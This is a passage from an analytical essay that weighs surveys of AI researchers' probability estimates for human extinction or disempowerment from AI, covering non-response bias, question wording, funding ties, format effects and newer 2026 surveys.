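This reaches 50 when *q* is about 48.6. So if non-respondents were just ten points less likely than respondents to give a figure of 5 percent or more, the true median would be below 5. A median of zero would require a much larger difference between the two groups. More than half of the non-respondents would have to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and only a quarter of respondents did so in 2022.

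Grace gives her main replies in the AI Impacts FAQ. She points out that nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. She argues that if researchers were avoiding the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, more of them would have quit when they reached one. She also calculates that the medians would still be 5 percent even if the least worried 5 percent had dropped out and another 5 percent had skipped the later extinction question.

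That calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of the extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, the share putting it at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 percent to 49, and the median would fall below 5 percent. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since many of them probably left before the page that mentions extinction. But at least one sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read through the questions and then declined to take part.

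Grace concedes that AI safety specialists are probably keener than others to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. Her best evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5 percent, which makes it very unlikely that enthusiasts produced the result. This is much weaker evidence about sceptics who didn't respond, because excluding the keenest respondents doesn't add the sceptics' missing views.

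*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general extinction question before it began. Their median fell in the 40 to 60 percent range. The comparison with AI Impacts' results is loose, because the attendees weren't a sample of AI researchers, the question had an added qualification, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Still, if most of AI Impacts' respondents had taken part because they were drawn to the topic, a median of 5 percent would be surprisingly low.

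The known differences in response rates didn't all bias the results in the same direction. In 2023, women responded at about 66 percent of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so more responses from them would have made the results look worse.

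For the 2024 survey, Grace added a link that let people say why they were refusing. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve answers are too few to show how common this concern is. As a better test, Grace suggests offering some researchers much more than $50 and seeing how the results change. Without that test, the surveys are good evidence that the typical researcher's risk estimate is above zero, but weaker evidence that it is 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

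### Loaded questions and missing mechanisms

Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to being asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Researchers disagree about whether anything like it is coming. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London, found that 51 percent of respondents agreed that "artificial general intelligence" is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, though the team did not define the term.

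His objection applies to the five-category question, which assumes HLMI, and therefore to the 5 percent figure that has recurred since 2016. It doesn't apply to the extinction-or-disempowerment question, which doesn't assume HLMI and drew answers that were no lower.

Dietterich also said that almost any result from questions like these could support alarming conclusions. That goes too far, because a median of zero would have been reassuring. His objection that the wording itself promotes the idea of an existential threat is stronger. AI Impacts raised extinction with every respondent, so it can't tell how many would have mentioned it unprompted.

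Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. The hundred-year and loss-of-control versions of the question partly address his complaint. Since naming loss of control raised the median, vagueness doesn't seem to produce the worry.

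Part of van Erven's complaint still holds. The phrase "inability to control" describes only what goes wrong first, not how people would come to die or lose power, so two researchers who both write 5 percent may be picturing quite different events. A government can't learn from the figure which of those events to guard against.

He also called such notions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. This objection concerns how people use the results, and it could be fair even if the results were accurate. Grace replies that it is worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that the various worries together make a general case for care.

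### Funders and affiliations

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both have ties to the effective altruism movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more and more people are reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. This objection resembles Piper's suspicion about the organisers but also concerns their funding.

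Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and she says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please funders.

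These are decent arguments against deliberate slanting, which nobody has shown, but they don't address the more ordinary ways a group's interests affect its research. People who worry about extinction are more likely to ask about it, and funders who share the worry are more likely to pay for surveys on it, which may be why the money was easy to find. AI Impacts publishes its wording, so anyone can judge whether a question is leading, but the choice of subject still affects what ends up in the headlines.

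Piper herself disclosed in 2018 that she had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. MIRI was one of the affiliations that Grace used on invitations to the 2022 survey. Grace tried various combinations of names and logos, including MIRI, Oxford and none, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says it wasn't a careful experiment. Piper was therefore reporting on work led by someone with a tie to an organisation she had supported, which is a good reason to check her article against the data. Her figures for the medians match the data.

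### Do people who say 5 percent mean something far smaller?

Someone who thinks a disaster is extremely unlikely may still write 5 percent, because a question about percentages brings to mind whole numbers from 0 to 100. The best evidence for this is a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace describes in the AI Impacts FAQ. They gave one group examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's answers were almost a million times lower than answers given as percentages.

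Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this undermines her results. A respondent who thinks the chance is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or much more, and she finds it hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny number. She knows of only one study that has found the effect. If reflection lowered people's estimates so sharply, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower answers, but theirs are somewhat higher.

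Her first argument works if people have a number in mind and only round it. But Karger and colleagues' result suggests that many people have no number until someone asks, and then take a cue from the format. The lightning example is also a cue, and it may pull answers down just as a percentage scale pulls them up, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The last argument is weak because people may have been worried before they did the thinking.

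AI Impacts could test whether the "1 in X" format changes the answers by giving it to a random share of its next respondents, as it already does with other changes of wording. Until someone does this with AI researchers, the 5 percent figure is better evidence that they take the possibility seriously than of how likely they think it is.

### Which catastrophe, and whose forecast

Grace concedes that nobody can separate extinction from disempowerment in the answers, and she thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total, partly because AI researchers she hears from tend to be more concerned about other things. She adds that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind, so a headline about "extinction" can mislead people about the kind of danger as well as its size. There is no reply to this objection, and the problem will remain until AI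 Impacts asks about the two outcomes separately.

Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't require them to defend their numbers. Grace agrees there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but she values them for two other reasons. First, people used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than those of whoever is in charge.

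It isn't obvious that trained forecasters would do better. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* notes that superforecasters and domain experts differ about tenfold on the risk, so the choice of group matters a great deal. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Being better at predicting progress doesn't make anyone good at predicting catastrophe, which has no track record to check. This objection also has little bearing on Piper's claim, which was only about what researchers believe.

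### Asking what worries researchers most

The University College London team thought that asking for probabilities hides the variety of researchers' views, so it asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 it invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers in an online repository, without offering payment. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3 percent of those invited. The survey is larger than AI Impacts' but probably more exposed to non-response bias, and the team acknowledges some self-selection.

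The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand, allowing up to three for each answer.

| Main worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Jobs | 7.1 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. The figure depends partly on how they defined their categories. AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment would cover some of the answers that the study put under "disempowerment" and "alignment and control". The three categories together make up at most 8.4 percent, since one answer can count in more than one category. No worry reached 11 percent, so existential risk was one of many minority concerns.

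These findings are consistent with a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction, because one team asked how likely an outcome is and the other asked which worry comes first. If every researcher gave extinction a 5 percent chance and the spread of AI-made misinformation a 95 percent chance, they could all name misinformation as their main worry, and the median for extinction would still be 5 percent.

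The two results are hard to reconcile, though. A 5 percent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and anyone who took that figure literally would surely rank extinction as their top concern. Most researchers evidently don't reason that way. Some may think the danger is too distant to worry about now, or that they can't prevent it. Others may not be very confident in the 5 percent estimate.

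In the London survey, 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, twice the share who were simply positive. This result supports Piper's picture of a divided profession and does not depend on asking researchers for probabilities.

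### Newer evidence from 2026

Researchers may have become more cautious about the speed of AI development, but three recent surveys can't establish this, because their questions differ and a change in who took part could produce the same pattern. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35 percent preferred progress slower than the current rate. In the London survey a year later, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is, since people can favour it because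 of concerns about jobs or fraud.

The Forecasting Research Institute addressed some of the complaints about vague questions in its own panel survey. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round held in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Panel members estimated how likely AI was to cause one by given dates under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

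| Scenario | Median expert, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 fall on either side of the 5 percent that AI Impacts' respondents gave for extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years. The outcomes differ, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count for the institute but might not for AI Impacts, while a permanent loss of human control that killed no one would count only for AI Impacts. Even so, experts who were given a date, a death toll and a description of the technology gave figures in the single digits or just above. The 0.08 percent figure also shows that experts will go well below 1 percent when the question warrants it.

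The institute also collected written reasons, which critics had found lacking in AI Impacts' surveys. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach the 10 percent threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050.
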